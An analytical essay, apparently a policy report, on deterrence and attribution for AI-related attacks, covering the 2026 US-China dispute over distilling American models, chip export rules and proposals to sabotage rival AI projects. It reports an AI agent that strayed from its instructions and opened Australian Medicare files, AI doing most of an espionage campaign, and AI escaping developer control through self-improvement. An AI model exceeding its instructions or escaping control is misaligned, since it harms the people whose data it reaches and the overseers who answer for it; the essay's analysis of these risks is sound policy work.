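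Even a pure improvement in the evidence can do harm. In another example, North Korea is the only possible attacker, and the United States retaliates if it is at least 50% sure that it was attacked. A suspicious trace appears three quarters of the time when North Korea attacks and a quarter of the time when it doesn't. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks a quarter of the time.

American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and they find it in a quarter of its attacks. When they find it, they are certain that North Korea attacked. But when they see a suspicious trace without the snippet, they now have more reason to think it is a false alarm. They retaliate for such traces a third of the time instead of two thirds, and North Korea attacks at a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter.

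Both results depend on attackers knowing roughly how good the defender's evidence is. If the defender improves its evidence in secret, it can only gain. Both results also depend on the defender deciding afresh after each attack. If it can bind itself in advance, for example through a military doctrine that commanders must follow, it should retaliate more readily after some signals, and each attacker will then attack less than before, or at least no more. But it should not promise more retaliation after every signal, because when the evidence is especially ambiguous, it may do best to promise less.

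For AI, this suggests that governments should be wary of tools that detect more agent activity without showing whose agents are responsible. Deterrence benefits much more from records that let a developer recognise its own agents, such as the credentials that linked the two investigations in July.

### When to blame in public

A victim that knows who attacked it may still prefer to say nothing. Edwards and colleagues model this choice as a "blame game", in which blame can mean anything from a public accusation to a counter-attack. The attacker may or may not be vulnerable to blame, and the victim either knows which or has to guess.

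A victim that knows its attacker is vulnerable to blame should always blame it. If it knows the attacker is not vulnerable, it should blame it only when silence would do the victim more harm than an accusation with no effect. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack, let alone blame Israel. An accusation without a response would have made it look weak. In 2016, by contrast, public pressure after the theft of Democratic Party emails made silence more damaging for the US government, and it blamed Russia, although President Obama doubted that shaming Moscow would work.

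A victim that has to guess should blame the suspect if the probability that the suspect is vulnerable exceeds (C − n) ÷ (g + C). Here g is the gain from blaming a vulnerable attacker, C is the loss from blaming one that is not vulnerable, and n is the loss from staying silent. This is the retaliation rule with n added. If g is 1 and C is 2, the threshold is two thirds when n is 0 and one half when n is 0.5. A government under pressure from its press will therefore accuse on weaker evidence, even if it reasons perfectly well.

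The model gives little reason to expect deterrence to work. An attacker that is not vulnerable should always attack, however good the victim's evidence. When the attacker is vulnerable, a more confident victim is more likely to retaliate, but future attacks don't become less likely. Edwards and colleagues therefore find that a victim rarely benefits from improving its own attribution. They recommend reducing what the attacker gains or increasing what it loses when blamed. They also think two rivals would be safer if both became better at attribution, because a state that can't identify attackers is an inviting target and may strike first.

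This is more pessimistic than the results of Baliga and colleagues, partly because the models cover different situations. Edwards and colleagues consider a single attacker, who cannot hide among other suspects, and much of the victim's doubt is about whether blame would hurt that attacker. They also admit that policymakers would struggle to estimate the model's inputs.

An accident or a third party can convince a state that its rival attacked it. If the state blames the rival, the rival has a grievance of its own and may attack in return. Two states can start a conflict this way even if both were content to leave each other alone. AI agents that stray from their instructions make such accidents more likely.

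A victim can avoid the question of whether an attack was ordered by announcing in advance whom it will hold responsible. In 2008, after Islamic Jihad fired rockets from Gaza, Israel declared that Hamas controlled the territory and would be held responsible for every attack from it. Edwards and colleagues note that Hamas usually did restrain Islamic Jihad afterwards. A government could similarly declare that it will hold a rival state responsible for anything its developers' agents do, which would give the rival a strong reason to supervise its developers. But a government that does not know what its companies are testing could not reliably comply, so the threat would fail Schelling's condition of safety.

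### The Australian Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health-insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of this until September, so for about three months it could not begin to investigate which machines or organisation had been involved, let alone whether anyone had given an order.

In the terms of Baliga and colleagues, this was a detection failure. Australia could not have retaliated in July whatever its policy was, and an agent sent by a foreign intelligence service would have been just as safe from retaliation over those months. By the time the government knew about the incident, it also knew whose agent was involved. The blame game would favour a public accusation at that point, because a company with customers and regulators to satisfy is vulnerable to blame. But opening the files is poor evidence of purpose,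 since a spy's agent or a stray one could have done it. Australian officials would have needed the agent's instructions and records, which OpenAI held, to tell the difference.

### The campaign that Anthropic attributed to China

Anthropic had the opposite problem in 2025. It could watch an operation closely but had to infer who was behind it. In mid-September it noticed suspicious use of its Claude models, and in November it announced that hackers had used them in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002.

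Anthropic said that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, but that people had chosen the targets and approved the important steps. If so, the attack was deliberate, unlike the accident at Hugging Face, and the open question was whether the people directing it worked for the Chinese state.

China rejected the accusation and said that it opposes hacking. A guilty government could easily say the same, so the denial should barely change anybody's estimate of who was responsible. Outside security researchers raised doubts that deserve more weight. They objected that Anthropic had not published the technical traces other firms would need to check its claims, and some questioned whether the AI had worked as independently as the company said.

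Anthropic was well placed to see which accounts the hackers used and what they asked for, which is strong evidence about the operation itself. But it had to infer the link between those accounts and a government, and outsiders could not check that inference. The company may have had sound reasons to keep its evidence private, as the FBI did at first in the Sony case. Readers' confidence that the Chinese state was involved therefore has to rest mostly on trust in Anthropic.

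The blame game helps explain why a company might make such an accusation when a government would wait. Anthropic had already barred Chinese-controlled firms from its services, so it had little Chinese business to lose, and nobody expected it to retaliate against Beijing. It therefore risked fairly little by being wrong and needed less certainty before speaking. A government that endorsed the same conclusion would face pressure to act on it, and a mistake would do it far more harm. American officials could reasonably have treated Anthropic's report as a strong lead while wanting their own evidence before punishing China.

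## Whether to punish a provocation or deny it success

A victim that has identified its attacker can punish it, hoping to discourage the next attempt, or put the same effort into making the next attempt fail. In 2026 the United States tried some of both against Chinese companies that it accused of copying American AI models. The copying seems to have continued, and a simple model of the attacker's choice helps explain why.

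### The attacker's sum

Let s be the chance that an attack succeeds, G the gain if it does, q the chance that the victim identifies and punishes the attacker, P the penalty, and k the cost of trying. The attack is worth making if:

sG − qP − k > 0

This is Schaub's comparison of expected values with each part written out. Denial lowers s or G, or raises k, while punishment raises q or P.

Suppose, for illustration, that s is 0.5, G is 100, q is 0.3, P is 100 and k is 5. The sum is 50 − 30 − 5, or +15, so the attacker acts. If the defender halves s, the sum falls to −10. If the defender instead leaves s unchanged and raises q to 0.5, the sum falls to −5. Either change would deter the attack, as would raising P above 150 or k above 20.

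Whether denial or punishment takes less effort depends partly on how the prize (G) compares with the penalty (P). Cutting the attacker's chance of success (s) by ten percentage points lowers its expected payoff by a tenth of G, and raising the chance of punishment (q) by ten points lowers it by a tenth of P. If G and P are both 100, the two changes have the same effect. If G is 400 and P is still 100, a point off s lowers the payoff four times as much as a point added to q. A developer guarding the weights of a leading model is probably in this position, because the weights are extremely valuable and a foreign thief's government may protect it from most penalties. Punishment works better against an attacker with a lot to lose, such as a company that depends on the victim's country for its customers.

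The choice also depends on the number of targets. A software company can repair its one product and be safer from every attacker, whereas a state with thousands of hospitals and power stations can't secure them all and may prefer a single threat of punishment that covers every one. The state must pay for defences whether or not anyone attacks. A threat costs little as long as it works, but carrying it out may be very expensive.

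Denial doesn't require attribution, because repairing a flaw stops even an unidentified attacker. But if attribution is impossible, deterrence depends entirely on denial. With q at zero, the attacker's expected payoff rises to +45, and the defender would have to push s below 0.05 to deter the attack. Even a modest chance of punishment therefore means the defender doesn't need almost perfect defences.

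An important exception is an AI company that wants to serve most customers but refuse a few. It must know who is asking, so a banned customer can get access by giving a false name.

### When punishment brings a reply

The sum leaves out what the attacker's side might do after the punishment. Suppose a government expects to gain 20 from sanctioning a foreign company, mainly by discouraging others, but to lose 30 when the company's home government retaliates. It would do better not to impose the sanctions, and the company can work this out too. If the prospect of retaliation halves q from 0.3 to 0.15, the attacker's sum doubles from +15 to +30. A government can therefore protect its companies just by promising to retaliate, provided others believe the promise.

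Even a victim with perfect evidence of who was responsible would have to decide whether to punish a provocation or deny it success. That decision is separate from the risk of hitting the wrong suspect, which sets the threshold for retaliation.

A penalty also deters only if the attacker can avoid it by not attacking, which is Schelling's condition of safety again. If the attacker expects to be penalised either way, qP drops out and the sum returns to +45.

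Denial usually provokes less than punishment, since a rival has little reason to object when someone fixes a security flaw. It can still cause resentment, as Project Glasswing did in Beijing by repairing software with a tool that China had no access to. Refusing to sell a rival something it has been buying is also denial, but the rival may experience it as an attack.

### The dispute over copied models

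Developers routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models. In the 2026 dispute, Chinese developers allegedly distilled American models without permission, using false accounts. The US government regarded this conduct as the provocation, while the Chinese government objected to the American response.

| Date in 2026 | Move | Type |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers and strengthens its defences | Denial, with some public shaming |
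| April | The White House promises shared intelligence and possible penalties | Both |
| June | Washington requires licences for foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Denial |
| July | The US Treasury secretary raises the possibility of sanctions | Threat of punishment |
| August | China promises "all necessary measures" in reply | Threat of punishment |
| September | US agencies name six Chinese companies and advise developers on defences | Denial, with more public shaming |
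| November | Washington restricts China's use of chips in foreign data centres | Denial, with penalties for those who help China evade it |
| November | China threatens countermeasures | Threat of punishment |

### Anthropic's accusations in February

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. They mostly wanted to improve their models' coding, reasoning and use of software tools. DeepSeek also prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which gave DeepSeek material for teaching a model to reason.

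Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access from resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another took its place. Closing accounts is therefore a very small penalty, and as a form of denial it raises k only by the price of a new account. The copier also keeps whatever it has already collected, unlike a burglar, who gains nothing unless he opens the safe.

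Anthropic also built systems to recognise suspicious patterns across many accounts, which would lower s, and tightened identity checks on the programmes that copiers abused most, which would raise k. It was working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers, which would lower G.

Anthropic said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, but it did not publish the underlying records. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the Washington research organisation SCSP, therefore treats Anthropic's figures as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic also had a reason to stress the importance of copying, because it supports export controls on chips. If Chinese progress depends heavily on American models,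 that progress is poor evidence that the controls have failed.

Anthropic caught MiniMax's copying campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. A company that can switch targets so quickly needs little effort to try, and MiniMax evidently thought the newest model's answers were worth having. This happened before the public accusation, so it can't be used to judge whether publicity deterred anyone.

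### The White House's charge and Alibaba

The US government took up the accusation in a memo of 23 April. In it, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to copy American systems, according to PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). The day before, a House of Representatives committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill to identify the companies responsible and allow sanctions against them.

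Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* separates the defensive parts of the memo and the bill from the deterrent ones. The memo promised to share intelligence with American developers and help them work out good defences. It also promised to "explore" ways of holding foreign copiers accountable. The bill would create a public list of attackers, and officials would then decide whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to them. The president could also freeze their property but would not have to.

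Just Security argues that this discretion gives the bill its leverage. The president can spare a company that proves it has stopped copying, which he could not do if the sanctions were automatic. This meets Schelling's condition of safety. But the same discretion also lets the president spare a company that carries on copying. Just Security acknowledges that Washington's responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property have long been disappointing. A Chinese developer that knew this would have put q fairly low.

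Lawyers for American developers worried that sharing information about attackers with competitors might break competition law, which weakened the companies' defences. Just Security called for the authorities to issue guidance that such sharing was lawful, as they had done for cybersecurity in 2014. Until they did, a network of accounts that one company had identified could keep operating at another.

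A letter from Anthropic dated 10 June gives some evidence on whether the warnings had worked. In it, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts, according to a Reuters story published by Euronext, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The alleged campaign ran from 22 April, the day the House committee advanced its bill, to 5 June, and was larger than the three February campaigns combined.

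If the allegation is true, neither Anthropic's publicity nor the White House memo deterred Alibaba. The size comparison is less reliable, because Anthropic may have become better at detecting copying. The letter also doesn't show whether the three developers named in February had cut back.

Chinese companies may also have doubted that stopping would help them. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai described the April memo as the start of "a new round of technology controls" in the name of distillation, and as a sign of American unease about China's open models. A developer that shares this view expects to be restricted whether or not it copies, so the threat of restrictions gives it no reason to stop.

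### The June licence order

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, issued the June order that made Anthropic seek licences for foreign users of Mythos 5. The order also covered a second new model, Fable 5, according to The Business Times. The restriction began on 12 June, and Anthropic later resolved the matter with the administration.

The order was pure denial. Officials did not have to accuse anyone or produce evidence about any particular user, but the order applied equally to a hospital in Britain and a laboratory in Beijing. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* notes that it came two days after the Alibaba letter, but that timing does not make it a response to Alibaba. The Business Times presents it as part of Washington's unsettled treatment of Anthropic, along with the ban on government use of the company's technology.

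A licensing rule stops only customers who admit to being foreign, so it does not stop copiers who use false accounts. Switching the model off does stop them, but no company can afford to do that for long. American agencies later alleged that Moonshot had extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Moonshot could have done so before the order or after access resumed, so the allegation does not prove that the suspension failed while it lasted. But if the allegation is true, the brief suspension did not keep Moonshot from getting the model's answers.

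### Sanctions threats and "all necessary measures"

In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, writes that the release compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle. SCSP puts K3 at 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, compared with 163 for Fable 5.

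Once Moonshot released K3's weights, the US could no longer deny it the benefit of any copying that went into the model, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The US could still punish Moonshot or make its next model harder to build.

In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened punishment, raising the possibility of unspecified sanctions if developers were found to have stolen intellectual property. The threat was properly conditional, because a company that had stolen nothing would in principle be safe. But Bessent did not say how large the penalty would be, and the two governments did not agree on what counted as stealing.

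American officials had raised the matter that month with Chinese regulators in Chengdu, according to *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. They warned that some collection of model outputs could amount to theft. The Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitment. Distillation is not illegal in itself. The terms of service of OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models, but a Chinese regulator has little reason to enforce an American company's terms.

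In August, China's commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" in response to the American threats, which was as vague as Bessent's statement. The unnamed sources in The Business Times said the countermeasures Chinese officials were drafting could include sanctioning American AI companies or adding them to one of China's lists of restricted entities. Either would do Anthropic little immediate commercial harm.

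China had better ways of hurting the US outside AI. In June, after the Pentagon added Alibaba, the carmaker BYD and others to a list of companies it said supported the Chinese military, Beijing placed export controls on two American rare-earth companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. On 5 August it answered American restrictions on Chinese telecoms equipment and other goods with tighter controls on drone exports, a ban on dealings with six US entities and a security review of imported printers (China Daily, *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs*, 2026). Beijing called these steps "overall restrained" and warned that more would follow if Washington introduced new restrictions.

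Together, the two episodes made the August threat more believable, although neither concerned copied models. An American official who wanted to sanction Moonshot had to consider what China might do to an American firm that needed Chinese minerals or drone parts. That firm would have had nothing to do with the dispute, and it would probably have complained to Congress.

### The September advisory

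The next major American move was a public accusation accompanied by technical advice. In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and claimed that copying was the core of these companies' development strategy. It is impossible to tell whether fear of Chinese retaliation kept the response this mild, because President Xi's planned visit to Washington that month would have been reason enough for caution.

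The agencies recommended that developers detect unusual use, share intelligence and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. Altered answers are a form of denial that reduces G, because training on them makes the copier's model worse. If the copier cannot tell which answers are bad, it must check them all, which also raises k. However, the agencies reported that the Chinese companies already tested answers for signs of tampering. A developer that wrongly suspected an honest customer would also give that customer worse answers without saying so.

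Other routes avoid the American developer's defences. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that direct attacks may be easy enough to stop, but that buying other people's conversations with a model is much harder to prevent. Those people may have been ordinary customers, so their accounts would give the developer nothing to detect.

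The advisory is stronger evidence than a company's complaint because the agencies can draw on intelligence that Anthropic lacks. It still deserves some scepticism, since either its dates or its list of copied models must be wrong. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor in the developers' progress, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

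The agencies were also careful about the Chinese government's role. They thought Beijing likely knew about the copying, which is a much weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered it. It might justify sanctions on the companies, and perhaps pressure on Beijing to supervise them, but it would hardly justify retaliation for an act of state.

### The November chip rules

On 16 November the US Commerce Department released its most far-reaching measure of the year. Washington already restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centres in other countries. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau, Russia or any of twenty other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced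 Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts providing such access.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure that American chip controls use. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A foreign data centre could therefore rent 700 of them to Chinese companies without reaching the limit. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting the chips between them.

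The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the US government sees a high risk that the chips will be diverted to unauthorised users. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports new requirements for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that officials will decide licence applications case by case.

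The rule works mostly by denial, which depends heavily on knowing who the customer is. An exporter has to find out whether a data centre's clients are Chinese-owned, directly or through other companies, and a client that hid behind a proxy to use Claude can try the same here. The rule therefore adds some punishment. Data centres that already serve Chinese-owned clients have 90 days to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions, and countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions.

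The rule is a poor response to distillation, however, because it applies equally to a Chinese company that has never copied an American model and one that has copied millions of answers. Neither company can avoid the rule by changing its behavior, so the rule adds nothing to the penalty for copying.

A chip shortage could even encourage copying. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can reuse an American model's answer to one expensive question. If the shortage raises the value of copied answers from 100 to 130, the attacker's net gain in the invented example rises from 15 to 30. Anthropic argues that chip controls limit distillation, because doing it on a large scale requires advanced chips. Both effects are probably real. Training on copied answers takes chips, but far fewer than developing the same ability from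 scratch, so a moderate shortage could well make copying more attractive while a severe one prevented it.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief raises a broader objection, that denying chips to China no longer achieves much. It argues that the American lead has shrunk from more than a year to two or three months despite the controls, and that China's strengths in using AI throughout its economy do not depend on having the best model. The second point is stronger, because a smaller lead doesn't show that the controls failed. The lead might have been even smaller without them. It also hasn't shrunk steadily. On SCSP's approximate figures, the gap on the Epoch index fell from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025.

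### Beijing's response and the state of play

China's commerce ministry responded on 17 November that it would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Washington had already issued the rule, so Beijing was trying to compel a reversal rather than deter a decision. It set no deadline and named no penalty, which made the threat easy for Beijing to postpone but gave Washington little reason to hurry.

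The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. By then, Beijing had only threatened countermeasures. The Chinese account of the meeting called for cooperation on AI safety. It did not mention the chip restrictions, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* points out.

China had suspended a ban on exports to the US of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have industrial uses. The suspension was due to expire in late November, so Beijing could retaliate by letting it lapse. But the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, in a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, thought that China should negotiate with the friendlier parts of Trump's administration and avoid restoring its controls on rare earths, because restoring them would wreck the trade truce. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new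 AI chip restrictions* also described the truce as fragile.

Both governments had reasons to wait. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December, and the truce was to run until 10 January 2027. American officials were accepting comments on the rule until 19 January, and the 90 days allowed to existing data centres would end in mid-February. A bargain reached before the restrictions took full effect could therefore still preserve China's access to many of the chips it rented.

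The chip rule fits poorly with the idea that denial provokes less than punishment. China reacted to the rule much as it had to Bessent's talk of sanctions, because Chinese companies were losing something they already used. American developers' improved defences against copying seem to have drawn far less official anger.

### Whether the copying stopped

The evidence suggests that it did not. Alibaba's alleged campaign followed the February accusations, and the alleged use of Fable 5 for K3 must have too. In November Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. But some of its main examples date from 2024 and 2025, so the review is better evidence of a long trend than of how companies responded to the 2026 threats.

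Beijing had not turned against distillation either. In January, eight Chinese government agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that includes support for distillation. Reuters found no instruction to distil American models in particular, but factory owners looking for cheap systems would have little reason to care which models' answers were used to train those systems.

Chinese developers had shown one sign of caution. In recent months they had asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ended and organised collection began, according to one person familiar with the discussions. They may have wanted to comply, or to get official approval for what they were already doing. Either way, the accusations had made them see some risk, and a clearer threat might have had more effect.

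Copying was easy to attempt, and the penalty was uncertain. American developers made copying slightly harder by improving detection, and Washington talked about penalties. Punishment will hardly have had a fair test until a company loses something valuable specifically because it copied, and sees other companies keep it because they did not copy.

### Developers against each other

The same measures work rather differently between American developers. In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's staff had used Anthropic's coding tools in breach of its terms. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard practice and that its own models remained available to Anthropic.

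Anthropic's decision to cut off OpenAI's access was both punishment and denial, since OpenAI lost a useful tool and could no longer study it as freely. Attribution was easy because OpenAI had used its own name as a customer. Anthropic also risked little by acting. OpenAI could have withdrawn its own models in return, but Anthropic did not depend on them, and neither company could do anything much worse without ending up in court.

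A developer may withdraw access to its models even when the customer has done nothing wrong. In August 2026, after SpaceX had bought Cursor, which makes a programming tool, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the final date. SpaceX's AI business competes with OpenAI, so the move would deny a competitor's subsidiary a valuable supply. Short of a change of owner, Cursor could not regain access by behaving better. The decision might still deter other start-ups that rely on OpenAI's models from selling themselves to one of its competitors.

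Developers can also sue. In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's employees to obtain trade secrets. OpenAI denied this. A court can order both sides to hand over documents, which makes it more likely that a guilty company will be identified, and it can impose a penalty without inviting retaliation outside the courts. But lawsuits are slow, and they are of limited use against a Chinese developer with few assets in the United States. A company that proved its case in open court might also have to reveal how it detects copying.

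### A declared policy or deliberate ambiguity

Private companies cannot impose penalties large enough to deter a foreign state, so the threat would have to come from a government. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) sets out an agenda based on interviews with more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research. Its top priority by importance is a national AI deterrence strategy, with clear policies to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI systems.

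The ranking summarizes expert opinion and does not show that such a strategy would work. A simple online hub of security guidance came first in the separate ranking for cost-effectiveness. Some contributors work for companies that sell security services, but the deterrence strategy is not among the proposals the paper identifies as closely aligned with those services.

The main argument for declaring a policy is that a rival must know a rule to obey it. A declaration could state which acts count, such as stealing model weights or damaging a training centre, which would raise the rival's estimate of q before anything happens. It would also make it harder for the government to stay silent afterwards, because allies and voters would know what it had promised. This matters most for sabotage, which some strategists want states to threaten against one another's AI projects. A government that declares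 sabotage unacceptable will find it harder to keep the option of using it.

Ambiguity has advantages too. A red line against stealing model weights might suggest that copying a model through false accounts is tolerable. When evidence is weak, a government that has promised a specific punishment must either impose it anyway or visibly back down, and backing down makes its next promise less believable. Baliga and colleagues' model supports part of this case, since it implies that a state should not promise more retaliation when the evidence is especially unclear. Just Security's argument for discretionary sanctions also supports ambiguity, because a president who is free to wait can bargain.

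A government can combine the two by declaring what it forbids without specifying the punishment, much as the US does for cyber-attacks. This would work fairly well for model weights, since almost everyone agrees that breaking into a company and taking them is theft.

Distillation is harder to fit in. The Chengdu talks showed that Beijing accepts no clear line between copying and ordinary use, and American developers distil their own models every day. If Washington declared large-scale copying an attack, it would also commit itself to punishing conduct that, according to its own agencies, at least six Chinese companies were already engaged in, one of them since 2024.

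## Sabotage as a deterrent to AI dominance

In 2026 the United States and China threatened each other's AI companies with sanctions and export controls, which can cost a company a lot but leave its computers running. Some strategists expect much harsher threats once a state seems close to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the state could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Those rivals would have a motive for preventive action, meaning an attack or sabotage to stop the state from becoming stronger.

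### Why a state might strike early

War destroys things that both sides value, so two states should usually be able to find a bargain that each prefers to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why they sometimes fail to do so. One reason he gave is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise to be generous later, but nothing will force it to keep the promise once it is strong, so its rival may prefer to fight now. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war in this way even if neither side is mistaken about the other.

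The numbers in this section's examples are invented, except for one researcher's estimates near the end. Suppose two states divide 100 units of wealth this year and another 100 next year. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.7 this year but only 0.2 next year. The winner takes all the wealth from then on, and fighting costs each side 20. War this year is therefore worth 120 to the declining state (0.7 × 200 − 20). If it waits, the rising state can give it at most 100 this year. Next year a war would be worth nothing to it (0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0), so the rising state would have no reason to give it anything. Peace is worth at most 100 to the declining state, so it attacks this year.

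Both states would do better if the rising one handed over 100 this year and 30 next year. The declining state would get 130 instead of the 120 it expects from war, and the rising state would keep 70 instead of 40. But next year the rising state would do better to keep the 30, and the declining state already knows this. If the shift in power were smaller, so that the declining state still had a 0.5 chance of winning next year, it could insist on the 30 then and would not need to fight now.

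A leading AI power would struggle to make a credible promise never to use its systems to overthrow a rival. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews the debate over sabotaging artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field. Delaney finds it hard to imagine a promise that would still bind the United States after it gained a decisive advantage, because ordinary international pressure would no longer work on it. He raises the possibility of writing into the AI's own rules that it must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a successor without that rule, but he doubts that the United States would accept such a strict constraint.

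### The sabotage threshold

A state deciding whether to sabotage a rival's AI project can compare the danger it would remove with the cost of acting. Sabotage is worthwhile if:

p × d × L > C

Here p is the probability that the rival's project will succeed and that the rival will use it against the state. L is the loss the state would then suffer, d is the share of the danger that sabotage removes, and C is the expected cost of sabotage, including retaliation. Dividing both sides by d × L gives the threshold:

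p > C ÷ (d × L)

If d is 0.5, L is 1,000 and C is 80, the threshold is 80 ÷ 500, or 0.16. A government would find sabotage worthwhile even if it saw only about a one in six chance of the project ever harming it. This threshold is much lower than the two thirds in the retaliation example because the loss from wrongly doing nothing is so large.

With these figures for L and C, no amount of suspicion justifies sabotage that removes less than 8% of the danger. The calculation also assumes that the state must act now or not at all. A state that can wait six months and still stop the project should often wait, since it may learn that the project is harmless.

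### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They proposed that states could deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, and called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one.

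*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, starts from the premise that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate everyone else. It treats the speed at which such a state could invent one weapon after another as the main danger. The most likely route to sole control is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help and a small lead grows rapidly. The developer might also lose control of the resulting AI, which would threaten its rivals and allies as well.

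The second premise is that rival governments will notice and will not trust assurances of peaceful intent. The third is that they can intervene. The largest data centres are hard to bury because of their size and heat, many developers protect their secrets poorly, and the best chips come from a few fragile supply chains. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that states will threaten to disable a menacing project rather than wait for its owner to finish it.

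Any great power might make such a threat. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* suggests that Washington might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might threaten the same against American ones. Putin has little chance of getting the technology first, so he has less to lose if nobody gets it.

The proposed ladder of actions begins with espionage and moves through covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centres. Delaney adds intermediate steps, such as hiring local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables. His list ends with nuclear weapons, including detonations high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across the United States. He expects China to be much less willing to take the later steps than the earlier ones.

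Different values of d and C show why a state would normally start low on the ladder. With L at 1,000:

| Action | Share of danger removed (d) | Expected cost (C) | Lowest p at which it is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt a training run | 0.10 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Secretly damage a data centre | 0.25 | 50 | 0.20 |
| Destroy data centres with missiles | 0.60 | 300 | 0.50 |

A state that could choose only one action would do best to corrupt the training run if p were between 0.10 and about 0.27, and to secretly damage the data centre if p were between about 0.27 and 0.71. Missiles would be the best choice only if p were above 0.71.

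Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that governments explain their escalation ladders to one another and discuss red lines, so that states do not improvise these attacks. They also recommend developing ways to verify what a rival is building, such as checking the location of chips and using AI to inspect data centres. The 2025 proposal also calls for data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. States would need to distinguish projects that threaten them from data centres that only serve consumers.

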